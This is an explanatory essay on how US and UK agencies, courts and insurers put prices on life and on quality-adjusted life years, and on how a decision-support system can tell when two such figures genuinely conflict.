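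Arnold & Porter are probably right about the law, but the critics have the stronger argument about the analysis. EPA gives dollar figures for the rule's costs but none for its benefits. The UK government warns in its manual that leaving the value of safety out of an appraisal "would effectively treat human safety as having zero value". At $12 million per death, the rule's costs of $22.6 million a year would break even if it prevented about two deaths a year, even without counting illness. Readers cannot easily apply this test, because EPA reports tons of pollution rather than deaths prevented. Milford suggests that EPA should always report expected deaths and illnesses directly, which would at least let people who distrust the dollar figures supply their own.

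EPA hasn't withdrawn its VSL of $7.4 million. Its page on mortality risk, updated two weeks after the turbine rule, still recommends that figure for any analysis that quantifies the benefits of lower mortality risk. A decision-support system that looked up "EPA's value of a statistical life" would find a number the agency no longer applies to the two pollutants for which it mattered most.

The practice has spread since January. EPA proposed looser rules for plants that sterilise medical equipment and similar goods, and estimated the savings to industry but not the health benefits lost through greater exposure to ethylene oxide, a known carcinogen. It also left out health benefits when it finalised limits for waste incinerators. In *Mercury and Air Toxics Update Repeal Petition for Reconsideration*, opponents of the agency's repeal of tighter mercury limits call its failure to price health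 benefits unlawful and arbitrary.

In March, NRDC and five other groups asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the turbine rule. Bloomberg Law's *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule* (2026) reports that the oil and gas industry challenged it too. The court may never rule on the pricing, because the executive orders behind the dollar comparison give nobody a right to enforce them, and the judges could decide the case on the emission limits alone. In June, in a separate case, the same court refused to undo the stricter national limit on fine particles that EPA set in 2024.

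EPA describes the gap as temporary. Administrator Lee Zeldin told a congressional committee in May that the agency was working on a new method and looked forward to having a number with the Science Advisory Board's support, as Bloomberg Law reported in *EPA Crafting New Way to Tally Health Benefit Costs, Zeldin Says* (2026). Outside researchers have kept using the old approach. In November, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated a health cost of about $780 billion from the extra air pollution caused by two EPA repeals, of standards for cars and for power plants.

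### Three British numbers for one QALY

British departments share one figure for preventing a death, called the value of a prevented fatality, which works like a VSL. The transport department publishes it, and the Green Book directs other departments to use it. In recent years it has been roughly £2 million, about a fifth of the American transport figure at market exchange rates. Like the American guidance, the Green Book rules out using such averages in emergencies or rescues.

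Britain is less consistent about QALYs and uses three values, the highest of which is the Treasury's £70,000. The 2022 edition of the Green Book gave this as what people are willing to pay for a QALY, in 2020/21 prices, as quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Does the UK use 15000 30000 or a 70000 per QALY cost-effectiveness* (2024). The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025) confirms that the health department was still using £70,000 to compare policy options in 2025. The price year matters here too, because Healthcare Economist calculated that the £70,000 had become about £82,500 by early 2024.

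The £70,000 is based on surveys, which the Green Book itself advises using only where there is no robust evidence from what people actually do.

NICE's limit for new medicines is a range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. The original range of £20,000 to £30,000 reflected NICE's past decisions and the judgement of the people who set NICE up, not data on willingness to pay or on what the health service could achieve with the money. The increase covers only technology appraisals, the process NICE uses for medicines, and not its clinical guidelines or other programmes. Two treatments with the same cost per QALY can therefore get different answers depending on which NICE programme assesses them. NICE won't reconsider drugs it rejected under the old range unless a company has a good reason to ask.

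The lowest number, about £13,000, is an estimate of what the NHS already pays for a QALY at the margin. Researchers compared spending and health outcomes across the NHS in 2008/09 and found that each extra £10 million produced 773 QALYs. *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* reports this as £12,936 per QALY. Later studies using other methods and data also produced estimates well below £20,000. NHS costs have risen considerably since 2008/09, so the right figure for 2026 is uncertain. The health department used a version of the estimate, rounded to £15,000, in its own impact assessments.

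One department therefore has two prices for a QALY. It uses £15,000 to estimate how much health the NHS loses when money goes elsewhere, and £70,000 to value that health. If a new programme takes £1 million from existing care, the NHS loses about 67 QALYs, which are worth about £4.7 million at £70,000 each. Software that uses one "UK price per QALY" for both steps will wrongly value that loss at £1 million.

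### A threshold from a trade deal

No government had changed NICE's standard range since the body began work 26 years earlier. The change came out of negotiations with the United States over drug prices and tariffs. Drug companies had warned that they would invest elsewhere, and the US government had threatened trade measures. On 1 December 2025 the British government announced an agreement. According to *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, a commentary from the health economics research organisation OHE, British medicines would enter the United States free of tariffs for at least three years, and Britain would raise the threshold and increase its spending on medicines from 0.3% of national income to 0.6%.

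The government expects the deal to protect exports and keep drug research in the country, and it wants patients to get new treatments sooner. NICE (2025) estimated that the higher range would let it recommend three to five more medicines a year, on top of about 70. NICE's chief executive also argued at the time that elected ministers should decide how much the service spends on health, because taxpayers fund it. OHE accepts this constitutional argument up to a point, but says ministers have no open, regular process for getting evidence before they change the number. It also asks whether any evidence supported £25,000 to £35,000 in particular.

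The drug industry had argued more simply that the threshold should rise because inflation had reduced its real value since it was set some 20 years before. Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026) reject this in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*. In their view, the threshold should measure how much health the NHS can produce with its last pound, which doesn't rise automatically with prices. By that standard, the old range was already too high. They cite an estimate that the drugs NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020 caused a net loss of 1.25 million QALYs across the population, because the same money would have produced more health elsewhere in the NHS. They add that companies will raise their prices to meet a higher threshold, including for drugs they would have sold for less.

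One forecast is that if the deal adds £1 billion a year to what the NHS in England spends on new medicines, displacing other care could lead to about 4,500 extra deaths and the loss of nearly 120,000 QALYs each year. NICE accepts that any treatment it recommends will displace funds for care elsewhere.

The size of the loss is more open to question. Losing 120,000 QALYs for £1 billion implies that the NHS produces a QALY for a little over £8,000, well below the £13,000 that the same critics cite. At £13,000, the loss would be about 77,000 QALYs. The forecast also counts only what the NHS gives up. If the whole £1 billion bought extra treatment at £35,000 per QALY, patients would gain around 29,000 QALYs in return. If it went on higher prices for drugs the NHS would have bought anyway, they would gain nothing. Either way, patients would lose more health than they gained. The government's main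 option for avoiding this would be to give the NHS new money for the medicines, but taxpayers or other public services would then bear the loss.

Ministers may have to revisit the threshold fairly soon. The tariff promise is only certain for three years, and OHE thinks its end could lead to a review.

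## What courts, insurers and past decisions imply

Courts and health insurers also put prices on life, and past safety decisions imply them. These numbers are easy to find and just as easy to misapply.

### How a court arrives at an amount

Under the old common law, a family could recover nothing for a wrongful death. Many US states changed this by statute in the nineteenth century, and *Dollars and Death* (Posner and Sunstein, 2004) describes what their courts now award. In some states, economic damages replace the financial support that the dead person's spouse and children would have received, and in others they replace what the person would have earned in a lifetime, minus living expenses. Most courts add non-economic damages for the victim's pain before death and for the family's distress and lost companionship.

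None of this pays for the lost life itself, which lawyers call hedonic loss. According to *Hedonic-Loss Damages That Optimally Deter* (Pressman, 2021), only Arkansas, Connecticut, Hawaii, New Hampshire and New Mexico allowed damages for it in 2004, and plaintiffs still typically cannot recover them. The usual reason is that damages are meant to compensate, and money cannot compensate a dead person. Courts therefore look at what the survivors have lost.

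Under a strict reading of these rules, some deaths lead to almost no compensation. If someone has no income, spouse or dependants and dies without pain, the award may cover only the funeral. Many older people living on savings fit that description, and so do children in states that count only the support lost by dependants. But juries have wide discretion and little guidance, and they often award more than the formal rules imply.

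As a result, awards vary enormously. In Posner and Sunstein's better data set, which covers cases from 2001 in the 75 largest US counties, they ranged from $705 to $120 million, with a mean of about $3.8 million and a median of $961,000. A few huge awards pull the mean far above the median, so the median is the better guide to a typical case. Most agencies then valued a prevented death at $5 million to $6.5 million. In 2025 prices the median award is about $1.75 million, roughly an eighth of the transport department's current figure. The comparison is rough because the data are a quarter of a century old, but courts in most states still leave out the item that makes the biggest difference.

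A formula can narrow the spread of awards considerably. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress set up a fund for the victims' families that considered much the same factors as a court. It paid for lost earnings up to retirement, minus the victim's own spending, and added a fixed $250,000 per victim and $100,000 for a surviving spouse and for each child. The 2,878 families received about $2.1 million on average. The standard deviation was $1.4 million, compared with $11.7 million for the jury awards.

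### One hazard, two deaths

Suppose the warning signals at a railway crossing fail and trains kill two drivers. One is 45, earns $300,000 a year after tax, spends $90,000 of it on personal needs and supports a spouse and two children. The other is 78, widowed and retired, and has grown children who need no support.

The first family has lost $210,000 a year for the 20 years until retirement. Discounted at 3% a year, that comes to about $3.1 million. The second family has lost no support.

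| | Earner, aged 45 | Retired person, aged 78 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Court: lost support | $3.1 million | Nothing |
| Court: family's distress | Whatever the jury decides | Whatever the jury decides |
| Court: the person's own lost life (most states) | Nothing | Nothing |
| Regulator: preventing the death | $14.2 million | $14.2 million |

For the retired person, the size of the award depends almost entirely on the jury. Posner and Sunstein list the case of a 77-year-old who died in a collision between a train and a car in New York, where the award was $10,000. The death of an 81-year-old in a car accident in Washington, DC, led to an award of $1.75 million.

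The regulator cannot know who will be at the crossing when the signals fail, so it uses an average. If better signals would cost $6 million and prevent two deaths, the benefit is $28.4 million at the transport department's figure, so the signals are clearly worth buying. A railway that counted only the lost support it would have to pay for these two drivers would put the benefit at $3.1 million and keep the old signals. It would have even less reason to replace them if most drivers using the crossing were retired.

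### Should courts use the regulators' figure?

Posner and Sunstein argue that courts and agencies both make mistakes in valuing deaths. Damages compensate families, but they also give companies a reason to take care, even though the victim can no longer be compensated. Suppose each person exposed to a 1-in-10,000 risk of death would pay $600 to avoid it. A company that had to pay everyone $600 in advance would take the risk fully into account. Courts can't easily identify all those people in advance, but they can create the same incentive by charging the company the matching VSL, $6 million, for each death. The incentive would be the same even if the money went to the government. They estimate that adding hedonic loss (the victim's loss of the enjoyment of life) and their other reforms would at least double the average award. They also want agencies to follow courts in counting dependants'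 losses and letting the value vary from person to person.

Pressman agrees that current damages deter too little but objects to using the VSL to fix this. A VSL depends on what the victim could afford to pay for safety, so a company would owe less for killing a poor person than for killing a rich one who had just as much happiness to lose. Pressman would instead convert the lost happiness into money according to the wealth of whoever imposes the risk. That removes the discount for poor victims, but courts would have to work out how much a given sum matters to a particular company, and it isn't obvious how.

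Posner and Sunstein accept that if regulators already require every precaution that is worth its cost, also charging companies the full VSL may add legal expense and make them too cautious. A court award well below the VSL is therefore a poor guide to how much safety to buy, but it doesn't prove that the legal system as a whole undervalues safety.

*Misuses and Proper Uses of Hedonic Values of Life* (Viscusi, 2000) lists a few kinds of lawsuit where the VSL might properly be used, including the Ford Pinto litigation. Viscusi is the economist who took the VSL to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration.

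### The Ford Pinto

In 1972 a Ford Pinto caught fire after another car hit it from behind on a freeway. The driver died, and Richard Grimshaw, a 13-year-old passenger, was badly injured. In 1978 a jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate, but the courts later cut this to $3.5 million. The litigation became notorious because of an internal Ford analysis that valued a burn death at $200,000.

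The magazine Mother Jones printed the arithmetic in *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977):

- Benefits: 180 deaths × $200,000, plus 180 serious burns × $67,000, plus 2,100 burned vehicles × $700, or about $49.5 million.
- Costs: 12.5 million cars and light trucks × $11, or about $137.5 million.

Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, explains that Ford did the study behind this sum because it expected a federal safety rule, and that the study had nothing to do with rear impacts. The memo's heading refers to a rollover test, and the 12.5 million vehicles were the whole industry's sales, not Ford's. The popular story that Ford used the sum to decide that paying for burned customers was cheaper than moving the Pinto's fuel tank is wrong.

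Ford almost certainly took its $200,000 figure from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, though Viscusi traces it to the amounts that courts typically awarded for a death. Mother Jones' *What’s Your Life Worth?* reproduces a 1972 table from the regulator that puts the cost to society of a traffic death at $200,725, which is too close to Ford's figure to be a likely coincidence. The total includes $173,300 for lost productivity and $10,000 for the victim's pain and suffering. The magazine could find nobody at Ford or in the government who could explain the $10,000.

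If so, Ford was using an official number, but it measured the wrong thing. Court awards and the regulator's table both mainly measured the income or output lost when somebody dies, not what drivers would pay to reduce their risk of burning. With the other entries unchanged, the switching value in Ford's analysis is ($137.5 million − $13.5 million) ÷ 180, or about $690,000 per death. The VSL of $3 million to $4 million that Viscusi used about a decade later would be roughly $1.3 million to $1.7 million in early-1970s prices, and at that value the design change easily passes the cost-benefit test. However, Ford had few VSL estimates to draw on in 1973.

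The company might have lost in court even with a better figure for the value of a life. Jurors considering one driver's death will compare it with the $11 cost of fixing one vehicle, not the $137.5 million cost of fixing all 12.5 million. Ford, Chrysler and General Motors (GM) all did such analyses, and plaintiffs used them to show that the companies had known about a danger and failed to fix it.

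Viscusi suspects that GM responded by no longer discussing safety frankly, though the causal link is unproven. GM told staff in one memo to keep words such as "defect", "dangerous" and "safety" out of their reports. In 2007 GM estimated that recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch would cost $100 million. It published no estimate of how many people the switch would kill, and it didn't begin the recall until 2014. GM later counted 13 deaths. At the $9.1 million per death that the transport department then used, preventing them would have been worth $118 million. By January 2015 the administrator of GM's compensation scheme had accepted 50 death claims. If GM had foreseen those 50 deaths in 2007, refusing to spend $100 million would have implied that it valued each life at less than $2 million.

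### What insurers pay for

A life insurance payout is closer to the economic part of a court award than to a price on a life. People choose the amount by asking what their family would need without their income, and they never receive the money themselves. The amount doesn't show how much they value staying alive, and a single person who values it highly may buy no policy. The premium doesn't show this either, because it depends on how likely the insurer thinks the death is, not on what the customer would pay to prevent it.

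Health insurance is more informative, because insurers have to decide which treatments to pay for. The best-known US benchmark comes from the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), a private research organisation that assesses new drugs. ICER considers a price of $100,000 to $150,000 per QALY reasonable. Insurers can cite this unofficial benchmark when they negotiate with drug companies, but they don't have to follow it.

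HHS's figure of $726,000 per QALY is five to seven times ICER's range. Multiplying ICER's range by the 19.5 discounted QALYs that HHS attributes to an average 40-year-old gives $2.0 million to $2.9 million for the rest of that person's life, compared with HHS's $14.1 million. Like NICE's threshold, ICER's range applies to spending from a shared pool. When insurers pay more for drugs, premiums rise, and some people may drop their cover or put off care.

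The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the largest US health insurer, from using dollars per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), or any similar measure that discounts a life because of disability, as a threshold for what it covers or pays. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which lets Medicare negotiate some drug prices, also bars it from using evidence in a way that gives less value to extending the life of someone who is elderly, disabled or terminally ill.

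Congress was worried about cases like this one. A drug costs $150,000 and gives a patient two more years of life. If the patient has a disability that puts the health weight at 0.5, the drug adds one QALY, which puts it at the top of ICER's range, $150,000 per QALY. A patient in full health would gain two QALYs from the same two years, at $75,000 each. An insurer with a limit of $100,000 per QALY would cover the drug only for the patient in full health.

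ICER's alternative is the equal-value life year, or evLY. It counts every added year of life as 0.851, the average health of the US population, no matter who gains it. Both patients gain 1.7 evLYs, at about $88,000 per evLY, so the insurer treats them alike. The two measures give the same answer for a treatment that improves health without lengthening life, such as a treatment for blindness.

The evLY has its own drawback. If two drugs each add two years of life, they get the same credit for that time even if one leaves patients much sicker. Critics regard this as a serious loss of information, and ICER reports the evLY alongside the QALY so that readers can see where they differ. Medicare's 2023 guidance on price negotiation mentioned the evLY but did not commit the agency to using it.

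These laws make a software tool's choice of unit a legal question as well as an economic one. A tool that advised Medicare to refuse every treatment above $150,000 per QALY would be recommending something unlawful, even if economists agreed with the number. Medicare's payments still imply a price.

### Five hundred ways to save a life

Past decisions imply very different prices on life, so software can't simply learn the price from them. The best-known evidence is a 1995 study by Tammy Tengs, John Graham and colleagues at the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis. They searched existing economic analyses for measures that reduce the risk of early death, from medical treatments to pollution controls, and expressed the cost of 587 of them in dollars per year of life saved. The median was $19,000 for health care and $4.2 million for environmental regulation, more than 200 times as much.

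A follow-up study of 185 of the measures estimated that about 60,000 more Americans a year might survive if the money went where it saved the most lives. Graham called the failure to do this "statistical murder". Politicians and think tanks circulated the examples. According to a summary by one of the researchers, published by NCPA, an advocacy think tank, controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $2.8 million a year and save at most one life a decade, or $5.4 million per year of life. The summary's entry for seat belts on school buses cannot be right as printed. It lists a cost of $1.6 million a year to save one child a year, but also a cost of $2.8 million per year of life, which is more than the cost of saving the child's entire life.

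The law professor Lisa Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman attacked such tables in their book *Priceless*. *Your Money or Your Life*, Cass Sunstein's review of the book in The New Republic, sets out two of their objections. The first is that a count of deaths ignores nonfatal illness and damage to wildlife, which are much of the reason for environmental rules. The second is that the tables discount future lives as if they were money. At 7% a year, preventing 1,000 cancers in 20 years counts the same as preventing about 260 now, so the cost per life of a rule against a slow-acting poison nearly quadruples.

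Sunstein concedes that regulators should count every benefit and that they have applied the discount rate for money to human lives without enough thought. But he doesn't think these are reasons to stop comparing costs with lives. His example is a limit on arsenic in drinking water that would cost $900 million a year and prevent at most five deaths, or at least $180 million per death. Somebody has to decide whether that is too much, and he would rather the government stated its price than left people to infer it.

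Heinzerling (2002) makes a more damaging criticism in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*. She accuses Graham, who had by then become the White House's chief reviewer of regulations, of misrepresenting his own research. The studies did not show that regulation was killing 60,000 people a year. Many of the expensive controls on toxic substances had never come into force, so reallocating their funding might have meant moving money that nobody was spending. Heinzerling could not prove that the follow-up had made this error, because Tengs and Graham did not supply the details she asked for. Tengs later published a reply, and Heinzerling answered that it did not change her main conclusion.

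This criticism matters for anyone inferring a price from past decisions. A rule adopted mainly to save lives gives a lower limit on that price, and a rule rejected as too expensive gives an upper limit. Software that averaged the costs of both kinds of rule would produce a number that none of those decisions implied.

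## When two figures really conflict

Two official figures conflict only if somebody would have to choose between them for the same decision. Nobody has to choose between HHS's $14.1 million and NICE's £35,000, for example, because one values the deaths that American regulations prevent and the other limits what an English health service pays for medicines. Other pairs are harder to sort, but these steps work for most of them:

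1. Restate both figures in the same unit, currency and price year. If they now agree, there was never a conflict.
2. Check that both have the same purpose, which may be preventing deaths, compensating for a death or rationing a fixed budget. If not, use the one that fits the decision.
3. Check that both cover the same people and the same type of risk. If not, again use the one that fits.
4. If they still differ, the conflict is real. Ask whether better evidence could settle it. If it could, the figures are rival estimates of one quantity. If it couldn't, they come from different political choices.
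5. Work out the switching value. Even a real conflict changes the recommendation only when the switching value lies between the two figures.

### One pair of each kind

A search for what the NHS pays for an extra QALY at the margin may turn up both £15,000 and £19,085, but these figures don't conflict. The ABPI, the British drug industry's trade body, explains in *Is investing in medicines harming the health of the UK population?* that the health department treats £15,000 as the research estimate in 2016 prices, and that £19,085 is the same amount in more recent prices. However, Vallejo-Torres and colleagues point out that adjusting such an estimate for inflation assumes the NHS still gives up the same kinds of care, for patients with the same needs. If that has changed, the true cost today could differ from £19,085.

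Two official figures can differ without conflicting if they serve different purposes. Posner and Sunstein compare the September 11 fund's $250,000 for each victim's non-economic loss with the $6 million that EPA then used as the value of preventing a death. A tool advising on stronger cockpit doors needs a figure like the $6 million, while a tool estimating what a bereaved family will receive needs the fund's formula.

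**Population.** NICE's standard range and its range of £100,000 to £300,000 for ultra-rare diseases have the same unit and purpose but cover different patients, so a tool only has to check which disease the drug treats. A tool that quietly applied the standard range to an ultra-rare disease would misapply NICE's policy, though people may well object to the policy itself on the grounds that a QALY should count the same for everybody.

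**Uncertain estimates.** The University of York's *Introducing ‘more patient reality’ into NHS spending decisions* reports that York researchers first put the cost of a QALY at the margin of the NHS at £18,317, with a 64% chance that the true figure was below £20,000. Their later study, Claxton, Martin, Soares and colleagues' *Methods for the estimation of the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold* (2015), put it at £12,936, with an 89% chance that it was below £20,000. Both estimates use spending in 2008. A treatment that cost £15,000 per QALY that year would have improved the nation's health on the earlier estimate and damaged it on the later one. The estimates conflict over a fact, so it makes sense to prefer the better study or to carry a range through the calculation.

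**Political choice.** NICE's old range of £20,000 to £30,000 and its new one of £25,000 to £35,000 have the same unit and purpose. Both are in use because the increase applies to drug appraisals but not to NICE's clinical guidelines. The Department of Health and Social Care's *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025) proposed letting ministers raise or lower the threshold, on the ground that it should reflect "factors wider than health economics", including the health of the drug industry. No study of hospital productivity could show that ministers had weighed those factors wrongly.

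Ministers can direct how much the NHS will pay for a QALY, but they can't change the opportunity cost, which depends on what the NHS would otherwise do with the money. NICE blurred this distinction when it announced that committees would still consider the opportunity cost of a treatment, "albeit at a higher value".

### Why £70,000 and £13,000 can both be right

The hardest pair to sort is the Treasury's £70,000 and the York estimate of about £13,000. Both are amounts per QALY for the British population, and the health department uses a version of each. But the Treasury figure is what people would pay for a QALY, and the York figure is what it costs to produce one. Even if people would pay £70,000 for a QALY, the department shouldn't spend £60,000 on one when it could produce one elsewhere for about £13,000.

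Call what people would pay for a QALY *v*, and the cost of producing one at the margin of a fixed budget *k*. Suppose a new treatment adds *H* QALYs and takes *C* pounds from the budget. Those pounds would have produced *C ÷ k* QALYs elsewhere, so:

net health gain = H − C ÷ k

value of that gain = v × (H − C ÷ k)

Since *v* multiplies everything inside the bracket, a higher *v* makes a good treatment better and a bad one worse, but only *k* can turn a bad treatment into a good one.

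Claxton (2020), in *Informing decisions about health care*, gives an example with *k* at £20,000 and *v* at £30,000. A treatment adds two QALYs. If it costs £20,000, it displaces one QALY, for a net gain of one. If it costs £60,000, it displaces three, for a net loss of one, worth £30,000. This loss occurs even though the treatment costs £30,000 per QALY added, the amount people say a QALY is worth to them.

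*v* matters once some of the costs or benefits fall outside the fixed budget. The calculation then becomes:

net value = v × H − (v ÷ k) × (cost to the budget) − (cost to everyone else)

With *v* at £70,000 and *k* at £13,000, *v ÷ k* is about 5.4, so taking £1 from the NHS does as much harm as taking £5.40 from households.

The health department does this calculation itself, using £15,000 for *k*. Drug companies outside the main voluntary pricing agreement must repay part of what they earn from selling newer branded medicines to the NHS. The Department of Health and Social Care's *2026 Statutory Scheme for Branded Medicines* (2026) assesses a cut in that payment from 24.3% of sales to 16.5%, which would lose the NHS about £7.5 million over three years. Dividing that loss by £15,000 gives 503 lost QALYs, and valuing each at £70,000 gives a loss to society of about £35 million. British shareholders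 would gain £2.2 million. The department went ahead anyway, citing a stable pricing system and the medicines deal with the United States, but put no amount on either. The decision implies that ministers thought these two benefits were together worth at least £32.5 million.

When a policy has little effect on a fixed budget, £70,000 per QALY is the right figure to use alone. The Regulatory Policy Committee gives the example of the government's 2024 plan to raise the legal age for buying tobacco. The health department valued the benefits of fewer people taking up smoking at £417 million. At £30,000 per QALY, then the top of NICE's range, the same benefits would have been worth about £179 million. Using the lower figure would have been a mistake, because a fall in smoking doesn't take money from hospitals.

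The gap between *v* and *k* also suggests that the NHS budget is too small. If the government raised another £13,000 in tax and gave it to the NHS, people would lose £13,000 of other spending and gain health that they value at £70,000. As the budget grew, the NHS would presumably move on to less productive care, and *k* would rise. The budget would be about right when *k* reached *v*, minus an allowance for the economic damage that taxes do. If each £1 of tax did an extra 20p of damage, *k* would then be about £58,000.

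The two figures have different price years, but even after correcting for this, ABPI's £19,085 and the £82,510 that Healthcare Economist (2024) calculated for *v* differ by a factor of 4.3. The £70,000 rests on surveys, which may overstate what people would give up. Schools or flood defences may be just as short of money as the NHS. *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* suggests using ratios like *v ÷ k* to divide public money between departments, which requires similar ratios for the other departments. In the meantime, NICE can't enlarge the NHS budget, so approving drugs at £70,000 per QALY would do harm.

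### The reallocation argument

Suppose a health service spends £6 million on a treatment that costs £60,000 per QALY. The treatment produces 100 QALYs. At £13,000 per QALY, the same money would have produced about 460. If the treatment is approved, other patients therefore lose about 360 more QALYs than its recipients gain.

In *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals*, Cross, Claxton and Hill apply the same reasoning on a much larger scale. They estimate that the medicines deal will cost the English NHS an extra £44.7 billion by the end of 2036 and lead to about 229,000 excess deaths, or one death for every £195,000. Elsewhere in the paper they use £153,000 per death. Departments value a prevented death on the roads at roughly £2 million. Part of that difference is not a real conflict, because people who die on the roads tend to be younger than people who die in hospital,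 but age is unlikely to explain a factor of ten.

The argument needs three premises: money can move, the estimates hold, and only health counts.

**Money can move** between uses within the NHS. The service normally has to fund a drug within three months of NICE's final guidance, and the money comes from other care. NICE neither chooses nor knows which care that will be, so the right comparison is with typical NHS services at the margin, not with the best conceivable use of the money. Cross and colleagues list help for smokers that costs at most £6,875 per QALY and could reach six million adults. The large unmet need for such cheap care suggests that spare money doesn't automatically go to it.

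Money moves between departments only when ministers move it. If a safety rule costs car makers £6 million, scrapping it leaves that money with drivers and shareholders, not the NHS, so the cost should be compared with *v*. If *v* is £70,000, a rule that costs households £60,000 per QALY is worth having, even though a drug at the same cost per QALY is poor value for the NHS. Anyone who applies the reallocation argument to private costs will reject safety measures that people would willingly pay for.

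**The estimates hold.** The drug industry has directed most of its criticism at this claim. According to the University of York, its researchers could measure how spending affects deaths in only 11 of the 23 areas of NHS care, and assumed proportionate effects on health in the rest. OHE (2015) objected that missing data had forced the researchers to make many strong assumptions. *Critique of CHE Research Paper 81* (2013) adds that local health bodies may have been pursuing broader benefits than QALYs, in which case the study didn't measure the cost of a QALY at all. The health department heard similar doubts in its 2026 consultation and replied that £15,000 was still the best estimate.

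A newer study, *Beyond the Margin* (2026), puts the average cost of a QALY in the NHS at £30,300 to £44,150, which is higher than the estimates of the marginal cost. A service that funds its best-value care first should have an average cost below its marginal cost. The study suggests that parts of the service may be inefficient, or that a lot of money goes on the dignity and welfare of people who can gain few QALYs. The marginal estimates may also be too low.

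The table shows how much this matters. The £27,000 is York's earlier estimate of £18,317, increased by the same percentage as the rise from £12,936 to £19,085.

| Cost of a QALY elsewhere in the NHS | QALYs from £6 million spent there | More than a treatment at £60,000 per QALY (100)? | More than a treatment at £25,000 per QALY (240)? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £13,000 | 460 | Yes | Yes |
| £19,085 | 314 | Yes | Yes |
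| £27,000 | 222 | Yes | No |
| £44,150 | 136 | Yes | No |

The case against paying £60,000 holds under every estimate. Whether to pay £25,000, the bottom of NICE's new range, depends on which estimate is right, so the critics' doubts matter a good deal for ordinary drug appraisals.

This calculation counts only health, but the NHS also exists to comfort people and treat them fairly, and ministers want a drug industry. OHE argues that the threshold should reflect society's priorities as well as health gain. But the other benefits of the £60,000 treatment would have to be large, because at £70,000 each, the 360 lost QALYs are worth about £25 million, four times the cost of the treatment. These other considerations also apply to the patients who lose care. If a committee gives extra weight to QALYs for severely ill people who would receive a drug, it should give the same weight to severely ill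 people whose care the drug displaces, though it can't easily do so because it doesn't know who they are.

I would rather have this premise stated than assumed away, but it rarely rescues a treatment at £60,000.

### Should the figure depend on who is at risk?

Cass Sunstein argues for varying the VSL because it is meant to reflect what people would pay to reduce their own risks, and they would pay different amounts for different risks. Many would pay more to avoid a slow death from cancer than a sudden one. When EPA proposed a limit on arsenic in drinking water in 2000, it listed this and other reasons why the usual figure might be wrong, such as rising incomes, risks that people don't choose, and the possibility that workers in dangerous jobs mind danger less than others do. It said that economists had not agreed on how to make all the adjustments together and that the data were inadequate.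 Posner and Sunstein want agencies to try harder to adjust the figure, though they accept that a single number is simpler and harder for interest groups to manipulate.

Varying the figure by income is more contentious. Suppose two people face the same 1-in-100,000 risk from their water. The poorer one would pay $60 to remove it and the richer one $140, so their VSLs are $6 million and $14 million, with an average of $10 million. A filter that removes the risk costs $90 per person. At the average VSL, removing the risk is worth $100 per person, so the filter is worth buying for both. But if each pays through their water bill, using the average VSL makes the poorer person spend $90 on something worth $60 to them.

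If the water company's owners pay instead, the poorer person gets the filter free, and using a lower VSL could only mean they don't get it. Sunstein's argument is therefore much stronger when the people protected also pay.

Defenders of a single figure say that governments owe everybody equal protection, and that willingness to pay partly measures ability to pay. UK government appraisal rules offer a way to quantify the second point, because they let analysts weight gains and losses by income, using an exponent of 1.3. A pound that goes to a household on half the median income counts as 2^1.3, or about £2.46. If that household's VSL is also half the average, the weighted value of its safety is 0.5 × 2.46, or 1.23 times the average. On this view, poor people's safety should count for slightly more than everyone else's. The weights don't change the conclusion about the $90 water bill, though,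 because they also apply to the poorer person's costs.

Age differs from income because everyone who lives long enough is young and later old. A lower value at 75 could therefore treat people equally over their whole lives, but a lower value for poor people could not. Equality can also mean either valuing every death the same, as a single VSL does, or valuing every year of life the same, as a single VSLY does.

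Americans argued about this in 2003 over EPA's "senior death discount", which valued people aged 70 and over at 37% less than younger people. In the Los Angeles Times' *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger*, one critic asked what family would "put a price on the life of a grandparent". The White House budget office replied that critics had distorted a small part of its approach, which had also helped produce a diesel rule that environmentalists liked. On 7 May, EPA administrator Christine Todd Whitman announced that the agency had stopped using the discount, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Administration Policy Shows No Respect For Seniors*.

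The official reason for dropping the age discount was newer research and had little to do with equality. Center for Effective Government's *Graham Advises Agencies on Valuing Lives of Seniors* traces the discount to a 1982 British survey by Michael Jones-Lee. A 2002 study by Resources for the Future found no meaningful difference by age among Americans, and Jones-Lee no longer defended the old figure. John Graham, the White House's chief reviewer of regulations, cited this research on 30 May when he told agencies to stop adjusting the VSL for age.

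That reason is weaker now than it was in 2003, because Ketcham and colleagues have since found much lower values among older Americans. The equality objection is still as strong, because it never depended on what older people would pay. A government that wants one figure for all ages should state that as a policy rather than rely on future survey results to support it.

### When a system cannot tell

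A decision-support system will often lack the information to tell whether two figures really conflict. A web page may give an amount with no price year, or a user may ask whether a treatment is worth its cost without saying who will pay.

The system should start with the switching value, because it can calculate this without knowing why the figures differ. The conflict affects the decision only when a treatment costs between £13,000 and £70,000 per QALY. A treatment at £9,000 passes on both figures and one at £90,000 fails on both, so the system can give its answer without resolving the conflict.

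For a treatment at £40,000, the system needs to ask who pays and whether their budget is fixed. If the user doesn't know, the system should say that the treatment is worth buying if households pay for it, but does more harm than good if the money comes out of existing NHS care.

The system shouldn't average the two figures. The midpoint, £41,500, is neither what people would pay for a QALY nor what one costs. With that midpoint as the threshold, a treatment costing £40,000 per QALY would pass, and each QALY it produced would displace about three others. Averaging is reasonable only for estimates of the same quantity, such as York's two. If the system can't determine whether two figures estimate the same quantity, it should keep them separate.

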